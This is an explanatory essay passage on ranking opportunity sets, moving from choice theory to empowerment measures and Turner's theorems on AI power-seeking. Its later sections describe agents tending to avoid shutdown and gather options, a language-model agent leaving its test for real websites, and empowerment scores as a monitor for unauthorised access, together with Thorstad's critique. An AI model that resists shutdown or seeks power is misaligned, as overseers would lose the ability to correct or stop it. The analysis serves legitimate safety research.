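- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the comparison of A and B depends only on how each taste orders A and B.
- Non-dictatorship: no single taste decides every comparison in which it has a strict preference.

Arrow proved that no rule satisfies all four if there are at least three alternatives and a finite number of voters. The one-job sets {a}, {b} and {c} are enough to apply his theorem here, because each taste can rank them in any order.

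The unanimity ranking satisfies the four conditions but is incomplete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The weighted sum is complete but violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, because it depends on the size of the values. With equal weights, {b} scores 8 and {a} scores 5. If b were worth only 1 under the changed taste, {b} would score 4.5 and rank below {a}, even though each taste orders the two jobs as before. To get a complete ranking without letting one taste dictate, the graduate therefore has to say how much better one job is than another, and compare these amounts across tastes.

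The voters can also be criteria, such as the quality of the best option and the number of options. Suppose a rule depends only on which set is better by each criterion, and resolves every conflict between the criteria in the same way. It can't treat every conflict as a tie, because {a} would then tie with both {b,c} and {b,c,d}, although {b,c,d} has more jobs than {b,c} and an equally good best job. So either quality always takes priority, which gives the best-first rule, or number always does, which gives the number-first rule. A compromise such as the sum rule requires numerical values.

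In *Some remarks on ranking opportunity sets and Arrow impossibility theorems*, Alcalde-Unzu and Ballester (2005) found that one of Dutta and Sen's axioms was redundant. They also found that Dutta and Sen's theorem on "generalized utilitarian" rules was incorrect, because such rules do not always satisfy one of the theorem's axioms, and proposed a replacement in the same spirit.

### Temptation and hard choices

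Kreps's monotonicity axiom assumes that an unwanted option does no harm, since the agent can always ignore it. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer (2001) developed a model in which ignoring it takes effort. The agent has one ranking for what she wants to choose and another for what will tempt her at the time. If u is the value of an option and v is its temptation, a set is worth

V(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y), where both maxima are over the options in A.

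Suppose job b has a large signing bonus that gives it a temptation of 1.5, while a has no bonus and no temptation. Then {a} is worth 10 and {b} is worth 8. The set {a,b} is worth 8.5, because she takes a but resisting b reduces the value by 1.5. If the temptation were 3, she would give in and take b, and {a,b} would be worth only 8. In both cases she should sign with the agency that offers only a.

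Gul and Pesendorfer keep the ranking complete and transitive but replace monotonicity with set betweenness, under which, if A is at least as good as B, their union ranks no higher than A and no lower than B. Dekel and colleagues point out that this allows for only one kind of temptation. Someone might be able to resist a sweet snack or a salty one, but find it harder to resist both. The set {healthy, sweet, salty} could then rank below both {healthy, sweet} and {healthy, salty}, which set betweenness rules out.

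Their own theorem covers such cases by allowing some tastes to have negative weights. If those tastes arise, the agent will still choose the best option under them, but beforehand she would rather limit what she can get. Lotteries matter even more here, because without them the same taste can have a positive weight in one representation and a negative weight in another. We then cannot tell whether she wants more options under that taste or fewer.

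Larger sets can also be worse because choosing from them is unpleasant. *On the aversion to incomplete preferences* (Arlegi, Bourgeois-Gironde and Hualde, 2020) considers people who cannot compare some of their options and know that they never will. Its example is the novel *Sophie's Choice*, in which a prisoner at Auschwitz has to choose which of her two children will live. She would rather have either outcome imposed on her than make the choice herself. Both {x} and {y} can therefore be better than {x,y}, which violates set betweenness as well as monotonicity.

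In one version of their model, incomparable options make a menu worse only if the person might choose them. A vegetarian who cannot compare chicken with turkey loses nothing when a restaurant adds turkey to a menu of chicken and a vegetarian meal, but the menu gets worse if the restaurant adds a second vegetarian meal that she cannot compare with the first. In the other version, any incomparable pair makes the menu worse, which may suit someone who has to rank all the options or who finds irrelevant comparisons distracting. Arlegi and colleagues' rankings, unlike Gul and Pesendorfer's, are generally incomplete and can be intransitive, because the model has no rule for trading the quality of the options against the difficulty of comparing them.

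This is the opposite of Puppe's rule for vague preferences, which ranks {a,b} above {a} because the graduate cannot compare a with b. The two views differ on whether she will be able to compare the jobs by the time she chooses. Keeping b open is valuable if she expects to know by the spring which job suits her better, but if she expects to be as torn as she is now, she might prefer an agency that offers only one of them.

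## Empowerment as channel capacity

Robot designers often cannot say in advance what a robot will need to do, so they face a version of the graduate's problem. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, wanted one measure that any animal or machine could use to decide which situations to prefer, so that designers would not have to write a new utility function for each task. They noticed that many things worth having bring more options. Money does this for people, and strategy in the board game Othello improved greatly once players saw the value of "mobility", the number of moves open to them. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) cites as a forerunner of this idea the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster's maxim that one should act so as to have more choices.

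Klyubin and his co-authors used information theory, which Claude Shannon had developed to study communication, because counting the available actions would not work. Two actions can have the same result, and one action can have different results on different occasions.

### Mutual information and channel capacity

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If X takes each value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

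H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, four equally likely outcomes have 2 bits, and a certain outcome has 0.

Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another. For an action A and the state S that follows it,

I(A;S) = H(S) − H(S|A),

where H(S|A) is the average uncertainty about the state that remains once we know the action. Suppose the graduate's agency offers {a,b} and always gives her the job she asks for. If she is equally likely to ask for either, H(S) is 1 bit and H(S|A) is 0, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If she asks for a nine times out of ten, H(S) falls to 0.47 bits, and the mutual information falls with it, although the agency still offers the same two jobs.

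Channel capacity removes this dependence on her habits. It is the largest mutual information she could produce by varying the probabilities of her actions, which for {a,b} is 1 bit. Empowerment is the capacity from a sequence of n actions, Aⁿ, to what the agent perceives n steps later:

𝔈ₙ = max I(Aⁿ; Sₜ₊ₙ), where the maximum is over all probability distributions for Aⁿ.

The random choice of actions is only used to score a situation. An agent that seeks empowerment moves to situations with high scores rather than acting at random. An agent's control over something adds to its empowerment only if the agent can perceive the results. For example, if a patient can make a particular neuron fire but never perceives any effect, Klyubin and colleagues don't count this control towards her empowerment, even if a neurosurgeon could observe it.

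### The counting rule in bits

If every action has exactly one result, H(S|A) is 0, so capacity is the largest possible value of H(S). Entropy is largest when all reachable states are equally likely. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show, in an introduction also called *Empowerment*, that empowerment is then log₂ N, where N is the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach.

The graduate's set {a} therefore scores 0 bits, {a,b} and {c,d} score 1 bit each, and {b,c,d} scores log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. Since the logarithm rises with N, empowerment ranks these sets as the counting rule does. The ranking is complete and transitive, and in a deterministic world it satisfies all three of Pattanaik and Xu's axioms.

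The first demonstrations used a maze. At each step, an agent can move in one of four directions or stay where it is, so there are 3,125 possible sequences of five actions. In open space these sequences reach only 61 different squares, so the agent's empowerment is 5.93 bits. At the closed end of a long corridor they reach 6 squares, and its empowerment falls to 2.58 bits. An agent that seeks empowerment would therefore leave the dead end, even if it had no goal elsewhere.

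The logarithm makes the empowerment from independent choices add. If the graduate can choose one of three jobs and one of four flats, she has 12 combinations, and her empowerment is 1.585 + 2 = 3.585 bits. The logarithm can also change the ranking when she doesn't know which set she will get. An even chance of eight options or one averages 4.5 options, which is more than a guaranteed four, but its average empowerment is only 1.5 bits, compared with 2 bits for the guaranteed four.

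### When actions can fail

Capacity improves on counting when actions are unreliable. Suppose the agency gives the graduate the job she asks for with probability 0.9, and otherwise the other one. If she asks for each equally often, H(S) is still 1 bit, but knowing her request now leaves some uncertainty:

H(S|A) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits.

The mutual information is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. This is also the capacity, because the two jobs are symmetric and so no other mix of her requests gives a higher value. The table extends the calculation to three jobs, with errors split equally between the two she didn't request.

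| Chance of getting the job she asks for | Two jobs | Three jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 bit | 1.585 bits |
| 90% | 0.53 | 1.02 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.08 |

Three jobs at 90 per cent reliability score slightly more than two guaranteed jobs, but three at 80 per cent score less. The counting rule ranks the three jobs above the two in both cases.

In less symmetrical cases, researchers find the capacity with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which improves the probabilities of the actions step by step:

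1. Start with equal probabilities for all actions.
2. For each action, calculate how far its distribution of results differs from the average distribution. In bits, this is d = Σ p(s|a) log₂ [p(s|a)/p(s)].
3. Multiply each action's probability by 2 to the power d, then rescale the probabilities so that they sum to 1.
4. Repeat until the average of d barely changes. This average is the estimate of capacity.

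Suppose the graduate can ask for a, ask for b, or tick "no preference", which makes the agency toss a coin. Each request for a particular job works with probability 0.9 and has d = 0.53, while "no preference" has d = 0. The first estimate is 0.35 bits. The probability of "no preference" falls from 33 to 26 per cent after one round and to about 1 per cent after ten. The estimate approaches 0.53 bits, the same as without the third action.

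The amount of computation grows quickly because the number of action sequences multiplies with every step. Continuous states make the calculation even harder. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) describes the algorithm as too slow for a robot to use while operating, since each round requires extensive sampling.

Capacity also depends on what the agent knows. If the agency always gives the graduate the job she did not ask for, she still has 1 bit, because she can get the job she wants by asking for the other one. But if the agency is equally likely to follow or reverse her request on any given day, she has 1 bit when she knows which it will do and 0 when she doesn't. Salge and his co-authors report a general result that better information about the current state never lowers average empowerment.

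### How similar and how good the states are

Counting options ranks a choice between two cars equal to a choice between a car and a train. Empowerment may rank them differently, depending on which states the agent can tell apart. If its sensors do not register colour, two cars that differ only in colour give 0 bits of empowerment, while a car and a train give 1 bit. If its sensors mistake one colour for the other 30 per cent of the time, the two cars give 0.12 bits, and adding a train raises this to 1.06 bits.

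With such a sensor, empowerment still satisfies the no-choice axiom, because a single option always scores 0. It also satisfies monotonicity, since the agent can give a new action zero probability. But, like Pattanaik and Xu's rule that counts groups of similar options, it violates independence.

This only partly answers the objection about similarity, because two options count as similar if the agent confuses them, regardless of how much the difference matters. If the colours are perfectly visible, the choice between the two cars again counts as a full bit.

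A designer can avoid this by leaving colour out of the measured state. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) builds this choice into the definition with a "sensor" that selects the parts of the state an agent seeks to control. But someone must then decide which differences matter, and the measure was meant to avoid such case-by-case decisions.

The objection about quality applies with full force, since {c,d} scores above {a}. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, show how badly this could mislead a machine that tries to empower a person. In their example, a robot chooses between two interfaces for a human who will act for three steps and has one of four goals:

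- The first interface has seven switches that affect none of the goals. At each step the human can flip one of them or do nothing, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits.
- The second lets the human reach any of the four goals. There are only 13 possible histories, or 3.70 bits.

A robot that maximises the human's empowerment picks the switches, even though they leave the human unable to reach any goal. Adding switches or steps can make the gap as large as we like.

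The example is designed to make empowerment fail, so the same researchers also simulated 50,000 random situations in which every outcome could be somebody's goal. Empowerment had a rank correlation of 0.58 with a score based on how likely the human was to attain each goal, so the two measures ordered about four in five pairs of situations the same way. Empowerment is therefore a fairly good guide to goal attainment when all outcomes matter, but it can be very unreliable when most of them don't.

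### Why the designers left goals out

Empowerment's designers would defend its indifference to quality. Salge and colleagues point out that most people would rather own a corkscrew, even if they have no plans to open a bottle. They think empowerment captures this kind of preparedness for future problems. An animal cannot work out how each action will affect its survival, so evolution may have given it a simpler aim that usually helps it survive.

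Klyubin and his co-authors accept that if an animal living in total darkness can produce a flash that it sees, maximising empowerment preserves both its eyes and the flash, even if the flash is useless. Salge and his co-authors warn that an agent maximising empowerment will not seek out a goal set by someone else if reaching it leaves the agent with little empowerment.

This reply resembles van Hees's defence of counting, which distinguishes the amount of freedom from its value. The argument is stronger here, because a robot's designers may not know what it will need to do. But it assumes that more reachable states usually help, and the switches show that this depends on what the states are.

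### How far ahead to look

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, object that the horizon n is arbitrary and that empowerment need not converge as n grows. Suppose the graduate's employer lets her choose one of three posts in odd-numbered years, but sends everyone on the same training course in even-numbered years. Starting from a course year, her empowerment is 1.585 bits if n is odd and 0 if it is even, however large n is.

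Measuring empowerment only by the final state also misses control over the route. Suppose two employers each offer a graduate a first year in one of two cities, followed by a permanent job in one of two departments. At the first employer, the city determines the department, while at the second she can choose any combination. Both score 1 bit at every horizon, since she can always reach exactly two states. But if she wants a particular city and a particular department, she can be sure of getting both only at the second employer.

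Turner and colleagues acknowledge that measuring capacity over whole histories could fix such cases. The first employer would then score 1 bit and the second 2 bits. Klyubin and his co-authors had already allowed for this in 2005, and Ruiz-Serra and his co-authors use a version of it.

But this still leaves an arbitrary horizon, which can decide the ranking. If the first interface had three switches instead of seven, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' formulas would give it 2 bits over one step, compared with 2.32 for the useful interface. Over two steps the order would reverse, with 4 bits for the first interface and 3.17 for the useful one. Turner and his co-authors prefer to average how well the agent can do across many possible goals.

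### Measuring language-model agents

Nobody can list all the web pages a language-model agent might reach, so recent work replaces capacity with "effective empowerment", which Vivek Myers and colleagues introduced in 2024. It is the mutual information between the actions the agent takes and the states that follow, without the maximum over action distributions that defines capacity. If the graduate is certain to pick a from {a,b}, her empowerment is 1 bit but her effective empowerment is 0. The new measure therefore depends on the agent's behaviour as well as its options, so it does not rank option sets alone.

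Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, propose empowerment as a test of general ability that needs no list of goals or rewards. Their method, EELMA, trains neural networks to distinguish the text that followed a situation from text from other runs. The networks give each text two scores, one based on the current situation alone and one based on both the situation and the agent's action. The average difference between the scores estimates how much information the action provides about the future.

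They first tested EELMA on small grid worlds and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could estimate empowerment directly by counting how often each state followed each action. The two sets of estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94. When they paraphrased the descriptions of the states, the counting method became inaccurate because it treated each new wording as a new state. Its typical error in the grid world was 0.30 bits, compared with 0.05 for EELMA.

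The results were more mixed in realistic settings. A test on WebArena, a set of simulated websites, compared GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and a Qwen model. Effective empowerment tracked rewards closely on three of the four sites, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94, but not on the shopping site, where the difficulty may have been reasoning about prices. The correlation across all the sites combined was only 0.39, although the best of the simpler measures of varied behaviour reached just 0.16.

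Three sizes of Qwen model were tested on τ-bench, which simulates customer service. On airline tasks, their empowerment scores rose with size from 0.59 to 0.71 and 0.74 bits, in the same order as their rewards. Three models would match by chance one time in six, so this is weak evidence. On retail tasks the order of the scores reversed, because the smaller models made up invalid commands and received a wide variety of error messages. The Qwen model tested on WebArena also had a high empowerment score on the Reddit site despite performing badly, because 40 per cent of its runs went to real websites outside the test. In both cases the agents influenced what happened next in ways that didn't help with the task.

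Effective empowerment may be more useful for spotting important moments. In a modified version of WebArena, an agent had to find a hidden username and password and log in before it could do its work. GPT-4o logged in successfully in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid credentials scored 0.27 bits on average and typing invalid ones scored −0.09. The negative score comes from the approximation, since true mutual information cannot be negative. A monitor could use jumps in the score to notice an agent gaining access it should not have, without a list of forbidden actions.

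Song and colleagues acknowledge that more options do not always mean more capability. They give the example of a salary negotiation, where one strong job offer can be worth more than several poor ones. Replacing capacity with effective empowerment therefore does not solve the problem of {a} and {c,d}.

### Training assistants to empower a user

Other researchers use empowerment as a training objective for assistants. In 2020, Yuqing Du and colleagues rewarded an assistant for increasing the variety of states a person could reach, and Myers and colleagues later used effective empowerment in a similar way. Both groups worked mostly with grid worlds and simple games.

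*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers et al., 2025) applies the idea to programming assistants, which often suggest long blocks of code based on a wrong guess about what the user wants. Its method, Empower, cuts an existing program at a random point and uses a language model to estimate how predictable the code that follows is. The assistant learns to write the longest continuation whose estimated probability stays above a threshold, then stop so that the user makes the next real decision.

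The link to empowerment is fairly loose. The mutual information between what the user writes next and the later program cannot exceed the entropy of what she writes, so predictable text gives her little influence. But unpredictable text, such as a variable name that is hard to guess, may still make no difference to what the program does. The method also doesn't check whether the user has more influence after the assistant has finished.

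The researchers trained three small models on 4,138 programming problems with solutions written by another model, Gemma-3-27B-it. They tested the trained models on 554 new problems, with Gemma playing the user. The baselines included untrained models, with and without a cap on the length of suggestions, and models trained to continue for 10 tokens (word fragments), 20 tokens or a random length. Empower had the highest success rate, on average 192 per cent higher than that of a baseline trained on fixed-length continuations. It also did best when a Llama model played the user, which matters because Gemma had written the training data.

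In a double-blind study, 18 people each spent 15 minutes with Empower and 15 minutes with an untrained model limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Of the participants, 78 per cent said they would enjoy using Empower more (p = 0.015), and 61 per cent found its suggestions more relevant, though the second result was not statistically significant.

| | Empower | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per participant | about 208 | about 333 |
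| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

These figures imply that participants accepted slightly fewer suggestions in total from Empower, about 17 each compared with 21. They may simply have preferred an assistant that interrupted and wrote less. A baseline trained to give equally short suggestions would have helped test this, but Ellis and colleagues included such baselines only in the simulations.

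The threshold also differed between the experiments. A continuation needed an estimated probability of about 80 per cent in the simulations but only about 6 per cent in the human study, a setting the researchers chose after a pilot. The participants therefore used an assistant that guessed much more freely than the one that did well in the simulations.

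## Power as average optimal value: Turner's theorems

Empowerment can rank a panel of useless switches above an interface that lets someone reach four real goals, because it doesn't depend on what anyone might want. Turner and colleagues instead define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Their measure, POWER, averages how well an agent could do at goals drawn at random. They use it to examine the common claim that AI agents with very different goals would tend to seek power.

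### The formula

Turner's theorems use a Markov decision process, which describes an agent acting step by step in an environment with finitely many states. The current state and the agent's action determine the probability of each next state. A reward function R assigns each state s a number R(s), which the agent receives each time it is in s. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less, so at γ = 0.9 a reward of 10 is worth 9 if it comes one step later and 8.1 if two steps later. A policy specifies what the agent does in each state. The optimal value V*(s) is the highest expected total of discounted rewards that any policy achieves from s.

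If D is a probability distribution over reward functions, then

POWER(s) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × E[V*(s) − R(s)], where E is the average over reward functions drawn from D.

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent collects that reward just for starting in s, and power should reflect only what the agent can still influence. The remaining rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ makes the weights add up to 1. POWER is therefore a weighted average of future rewards, and it stays finite as γ approaches 1, whereas V* usually grows without limit.

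POWER has the same form as Kreps's representation, with policies as the options, reward functions as the possible future tastes, and their probabilities as the weights. Its ranking of states is therefore complete and transitive once D and γ are fixed.

The formula applies to the graduate if each agency and each job is a state, and she moves from her agency to a job and stays there for good. If D assigns probability 1 to her current values, POWER is the best-option rule, and her four agencies score 10, 10, 8 and 2. If D assigns equal probability to her current and changed tastes, the scores are 5, 9, 8.5 and 5.5, as in the earlier example of uncertain tastes.

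### Independent rewards bring back counting

Suppose we know nothing about the goal and draw each state's reward independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. An agent that can settle in any of k final states will choose the one with the highest reward. The probability that all k rewards are below x is xᵏ, so the expected value of the highest is

∫ (1 − xᵏ) dx from 0 to 1 = k/(k + 1).

| Set | Number of jobs | POWER | Empowerment |
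|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | 1 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| {a,b} | 2 | 0.67 | 1 |
| {b,c,d} | 3 | 0.75 | 1.585 |
| {c,d} | 2 | 0.67 | 1 |

POWER ranks these sets in the same order as the counting rule and empowerment do, so the graduate's two worst jobs again tie with her two best. A measure that averages over goals is sensitive to quality only if the distribution over goals contains information about quality.

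POWER and empowerment can rank gambles differently. An even chance of having one option or a million averages about 10 bits of empowerment, compared with 2 bits for four guaranteed options. But the gamble's average POWER is about 0.75, compared with 0.8 for the four options, because the millionth option hardly ever improves on the best of the others.

The distribution D can also represent similarity between options. If the blue car and the red car always have the same reward and the train's reward is independent, the set of two cars scores 0.5 and the set of the train and the red car scores 0.67. But whoever chooses D has to include that information, just as the designer of an empowerment measure has to decide which differences the sensors register.

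POWER avoids both of Turner and colleagues' objections to empowerment. In the example where three posts alternate with a training course, the graduate's POWER from a course year is (0.75 + 0.5γ)/(1 + γ) with uniform rewards. This approaches 0.625 as γ approaches 1, whereas empowerment alternates between two values. In the example of the two employers, POWER at γ = 0.5 is about 0.62 for the employer where the city determines the department and 0.67 for the one that allows any combination. The gap disappears as γ approaches 1 because the permanent department then outweighs the single year in the city.

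Using the optimal policy creates a different problem, because the agent may not know that policy. Some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that a person who buys a ticket has the power to win. Turner and colleagues therefore also define a version based on the best policy the agent knows about. In their example, one route leads to two final states that are easy to find. Another leads to three, but two of them can each be reached by only one action out of an astronomically large number. With uniform rewards, the second route has more POWER (0.75, compared with 0.67 for the first). For an agent that has not found the two rare actions, the second route offers only one final state and scores 0.5.

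### What "most reward functions" means

Any result based on uniform rewards invites the objection that real goals don't come from a uniform distribution. Turner and colleagues' theorems avoid this assumption by comparing each reward function with its own rearrangements. They need three definitions:

- The orbit of a reward function is the set of functions that result from permuting which states get which rewards. The orbit of a distribution is the set of distributions that result from the same permutations.
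- A comparison such as POWER(s) ≥ POWER(s′) holds for most distributions if, in every orbit, at least as many members make POWER(s) strictly greater as make it strictly smaller.
- The options at s are the patterns of visits that the agent's policies can produce from there, with later visits discounted. They contain a copy of the options at s′ if swapping some pairs of states, and leaving the rest alone, turns every option at s′ into an option at s. The copy can leave out any option at s′ that is never uniquely best.

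"Most" is weaker here than in ordinary usage, because an even split within an orbit is enough.

Suppose the graduate is choosing between {a} and {c,d}, and she values job a at 10, c at 2 and d at 1. There are six ways to permute these values among the three jobs. Job a gets the 10 in two of them, and c or d gets it in the other four, so most permutations favour {c,d}. Her own preferences are one of the two permutations that favour {a}.

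The theorems extend this argument to longer sequences of choices:

1. If the options at s contain a copy of those at s′, then s has at least as much POWER as s′ for most distributions, at every discount rate.
2. Suppose the options after action a contain a copy of those after action a′, and the agent can reach the later states only by taking one of these actions or an equivalent one. Then a is at least as likely to be optimal as a′, for most distributions and at every discount rate.
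3. Now suppose the agent cares only about its average reward in the long run. Let X and Y be two sets of long-run patterns available to it, such as staying in one state or cycling between two. If X contains a copy of Y, and no other potentially best pattern uses any of the same states, the agent is at least as likely to find a pattern in X optimal as one in Y, for most distributions.

In each case, the reverse comparison fails if the larger set has an extra option that is uniquely best for some reward function. For the first two results, this part applies only to discount rates strictly between 0 and 1.

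The copy is needed because the proofs pair reward functions. If R makes s′ more valuable than s, swapping the rewards of the paired states reverses the order. After the swap, the agent can do at least as well from s as it could from s′ before, and no better from s′ than it could from s before. Since different reward functions stay different after a swap, every function that favours s′ has its own partner that favours s.

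The third result implies that shutdown is optimal for few reward functions when an agent has many other states it could settle in. Suppose an agent can settle permanently in any of ten states, one of which is being switched off, and each state has a different reward. Being switched off is then best under only one in ten permutations of the rewards. In the video game Pac-Man, the game ends when a ghost catches the player, while staying alive keeps thousands of other final states within reach. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal to avoid the ghost, even though few of them resemble the game's actual score.

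However, the third result concerns only where the agent ends up. A robot that maximises average reward will tend not to stay forever in one particular spot in a room, but it may still pass through that spot. It will tend to avoid shutdown altogether, because it can't reach any other state afterwards.

### A complete number and an incomplete prediction

POWER compares any two states, but the theorems cover only pairs where one state's options contain a copy of the other's. Suppose one agency offers two permanent jobs and another offers three posts that each alternate with a training course. Relabelling the states cannot turn a permanent job into a post that alternates with a course, so neither agency's options contain a copy of the other's, and the theorems do not cover this pair.

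With uniform rewards, POWER ranks the alternating posts higher if γ is below 0.5 and the permanent jobs higher if it is above. At γ = 0.9, the permanent jobs score 0.67 and the alternating posts 0.63. The order reverses if each state has a 1 per cent chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth 0, with the permanent jobs scoring 0.0199 and the alternating posts 0.0204. Permuting the states changes neither distribution, so each is the only member of its orbit. Since the two orbits give opposite rankings, neither agency has more POWER for most distributions.

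The theorems therefore give at best a partial ranking of states, which leaves some pairs unranked. Tarsney argues in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) that such gaps are common for any notion of power that agents with many different goals would pursue. The theorems may not give even a partial ranking, because their comparisons are like majority votes taken one pair at a time. Turner and colleagues warn that the permutations that rank one state above a second need not be the same ones that rank the second above a third.

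A state with more POWER also isn't always more likely to be the optimal choice. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads towards three final states and another leads towards two of them. With uniformly distributed rewards and almost no discounting, the first action has more POWER (0.75 to 0.67) but is optimal with a probability of only one third. When either of the two shared states is best, the second action is optimal because it gets there sooner. POWER is an average that includes how much the third state is worth when it is best, whereas the probability that the first action is optimal depends only on how often that happens.

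### Agents that are not optimal

These theorems assume a finite, fully observable environment and an exactly optimal policy. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) drop the assumption of optimality. They consider any procedure that takes parameters, such as a reward function, and produces a probability of choosing from set A or from set B. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if a single permutation turns every parameter setting that favours A into one that favours B.

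By the earlier pairing argument, each setting that favours A then has its own partner that favours B, so in each orbit, at least half of the settings that favour either set favour B. Turner and Tadepalli also prove a stronger version. If n permutations work in this way and never lead to the same setting twice, every orbit contains at least n times as many settings that favour B as favour A.

In a simplified Pac-Man with three outcomes, the player can be caught by a ghost, eat an apple or eat a cherry. If the ghost has the highest utility, swapping its utility with that of either fruit makes survival best. Since there are two such swaps, at least twice as many utility settings favour survival as favour being caught. The argument also applies to an agent that doesn't maximise utility but consults an arbitrary number from 1 to 6 and chooses the ghost only if the number is 1. Five permutations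 then make the agent avoid the ghost. The argument does not apply to a procedure that chooses the ghost whatever its parameters are.

Even picking an outcome at random counts as retargetable, because the larger set is then always more likely. "Seeking power" here means only tending to end up in the larger set, and does not imply that the agent represents or wants power.

The predictions also depend on what the permutations rearrange. The game *Montezuma's Revenge* begins with five possible actions, one of which is climbing down a ladder. Suppose the other four are fatal. A procedure that picks the action with the highest immediate reward is retargetable over actions, so under most settings it chooses a fatal one. A procedure that is retargetable over final outcomes usually climbs down, because reaching most outcomes requires the player to survive. Turner and Tadepalli think retargetability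 over actions alone is less worrying but also less useful.

Turner and Tadepalli suggest that better learning algorithms are more retargetable. The 2015 algorithm DQN could not learn to leave the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, so no change to the rewards for items elsewhere could make it leave. The later Go-Explore algorithm explores far more of the game, so changing which items earn rewards can send it to different rooms. This is a reasonable observation about exploration, but extending it to powerful real-world agents is explicitly speculative. They conjecture that different reward settings would train different internal goals into such agents, and that most of these goals would favour power.

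Krakovna and Kramár addressed training more directly in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). A trained agent may face situations absent from training, and many reward functions can give the same rewards on the training data but different rewards in new states. If one of these functions makes shutdown attractive in a new situation, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state that the agent can keep revisiting doesn't change any reward the agent received in training.

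In their model, the agent visits the shutdown state only once, so a reward of 10 for shutdown is worth 10. At γ = 0.9, the same reward at every step is worth 100. If γ is high enough, the swap makes avoiding shutdown the better choice. Given some further assumptions about training, the theorem on retargetable procedures then applies.

This narrows the orbit from every rearrangement of rewards to those that training cannot rule out, which makes the result more relevant to real systems. However, a majority of these reward functions may not have most of the probability, because a training method might strongly favour the minority under which the agent accepts shutdown.

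### Thorstad's criticism

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) argues that the theorems give little support to the claim that AI agents will permanently disempower humanity. He raises five problems in his critique of Turner and colleagues' theorems and an earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares in which an agent moves resources between regions of the universe.

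Showing that power is useful for many goals doesn't show that agents will pursue it, still less that they will do so at catastrophic cost to others. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources to the detriment of others, but their theorems concern keeping options open. Thorstad notes that an agent can even gain POWER in their sense by shutting down, if its goals favour shutdown. Turner and colleagues say they have not proved that superintelligent agents will seek power, so this is mainly an objection to using the theorems as proof that they will.

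Thorstad also thinks the models make agents wise enough to overpower humanity but too foolish to consider reasons not to. He attributes this "wise fool problem" to the models' use of reinforcement learning, in which a reward attached to each state drives all behaviour. The objection is weaker against Turner and Tadepalli, whose main theorem covers any retargetable procedure, however sophisticated its reasoning. But they would still need to show that a sophisticated agent is retargetable towards harmful outcomes.

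A closely related complaint is that the models leave out morality. Thorstad imagines an agent that can help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. In three quarters of the ways to assign four different values to these acts, helping is not the best act, but this is no reason to expect a decent agent to harm her. In Turner and Tadepalli's terms, an agent that helps under every setting is not retargetable towards harm, and they list such agents among the cases their results do not cover. Neither side's argument settles whether training can produce such an agent, which is an empirical question.

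His most serious objection is that the theorems ignore what designers do. An agent that maximises its own expected reward has no reason to care what it would have done under permuted rewards. The permutations matter only if the designers or the environment could easily have produced them. Turner and colleagues accept that designers try to specify good reward functions and that some members of an orbit are more likely than others. They reply that it may still be hard to specify a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Krakovna and Kramár point out one reason it might be hard, which is that the training data may not distinguish the intended function from a permuted one.

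Finally, Thorstad doubts that the threat would last, because there may be a simple fix. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, its options contain a copy of those in every other region, so most reward functions make it optimal to enter. With uniform rewards, a Dreamland of ten states has an average optimal value of 0.91, compared with 0.67 for a room with two final states.

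Thorstad thinks this presents Turner and colleagues with a dilemma. If agents would enter Dreamland, designers could prevent the threat by telling them about Dreamland. If agents would see that the sheep-counting states are much the same, and value them alike, then their behavior can't be predicted by counting states. He is more sympathetic to the second answer, but points out that it also undermines the argument about shutdown, which relies on shutdown being only one state among many.

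The objection about the blue car and the red car applies here too, because in the orbit theorems ten ways of counting sheep are ten separate states, each of which can have its own reward. If an agent values all ten alike, its reward function belongs to some orbit, but most permutations of that function give the ten states different rewards. The theorems remain true, but they don't establish how much weight those permutations deserve.

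However, Dreamland does not show that a real agent would accept being switched off, because an agent may have reasons to resist shutdown that don't depend on counting states. An agent with an unfinished task may have to stay on to finish it, and would then have the same reason to stay out of Dreamland. This argument relies on an assumption about what the agent wants, which is the kind of substantive assumption that Thorstad says the theorems leave out.

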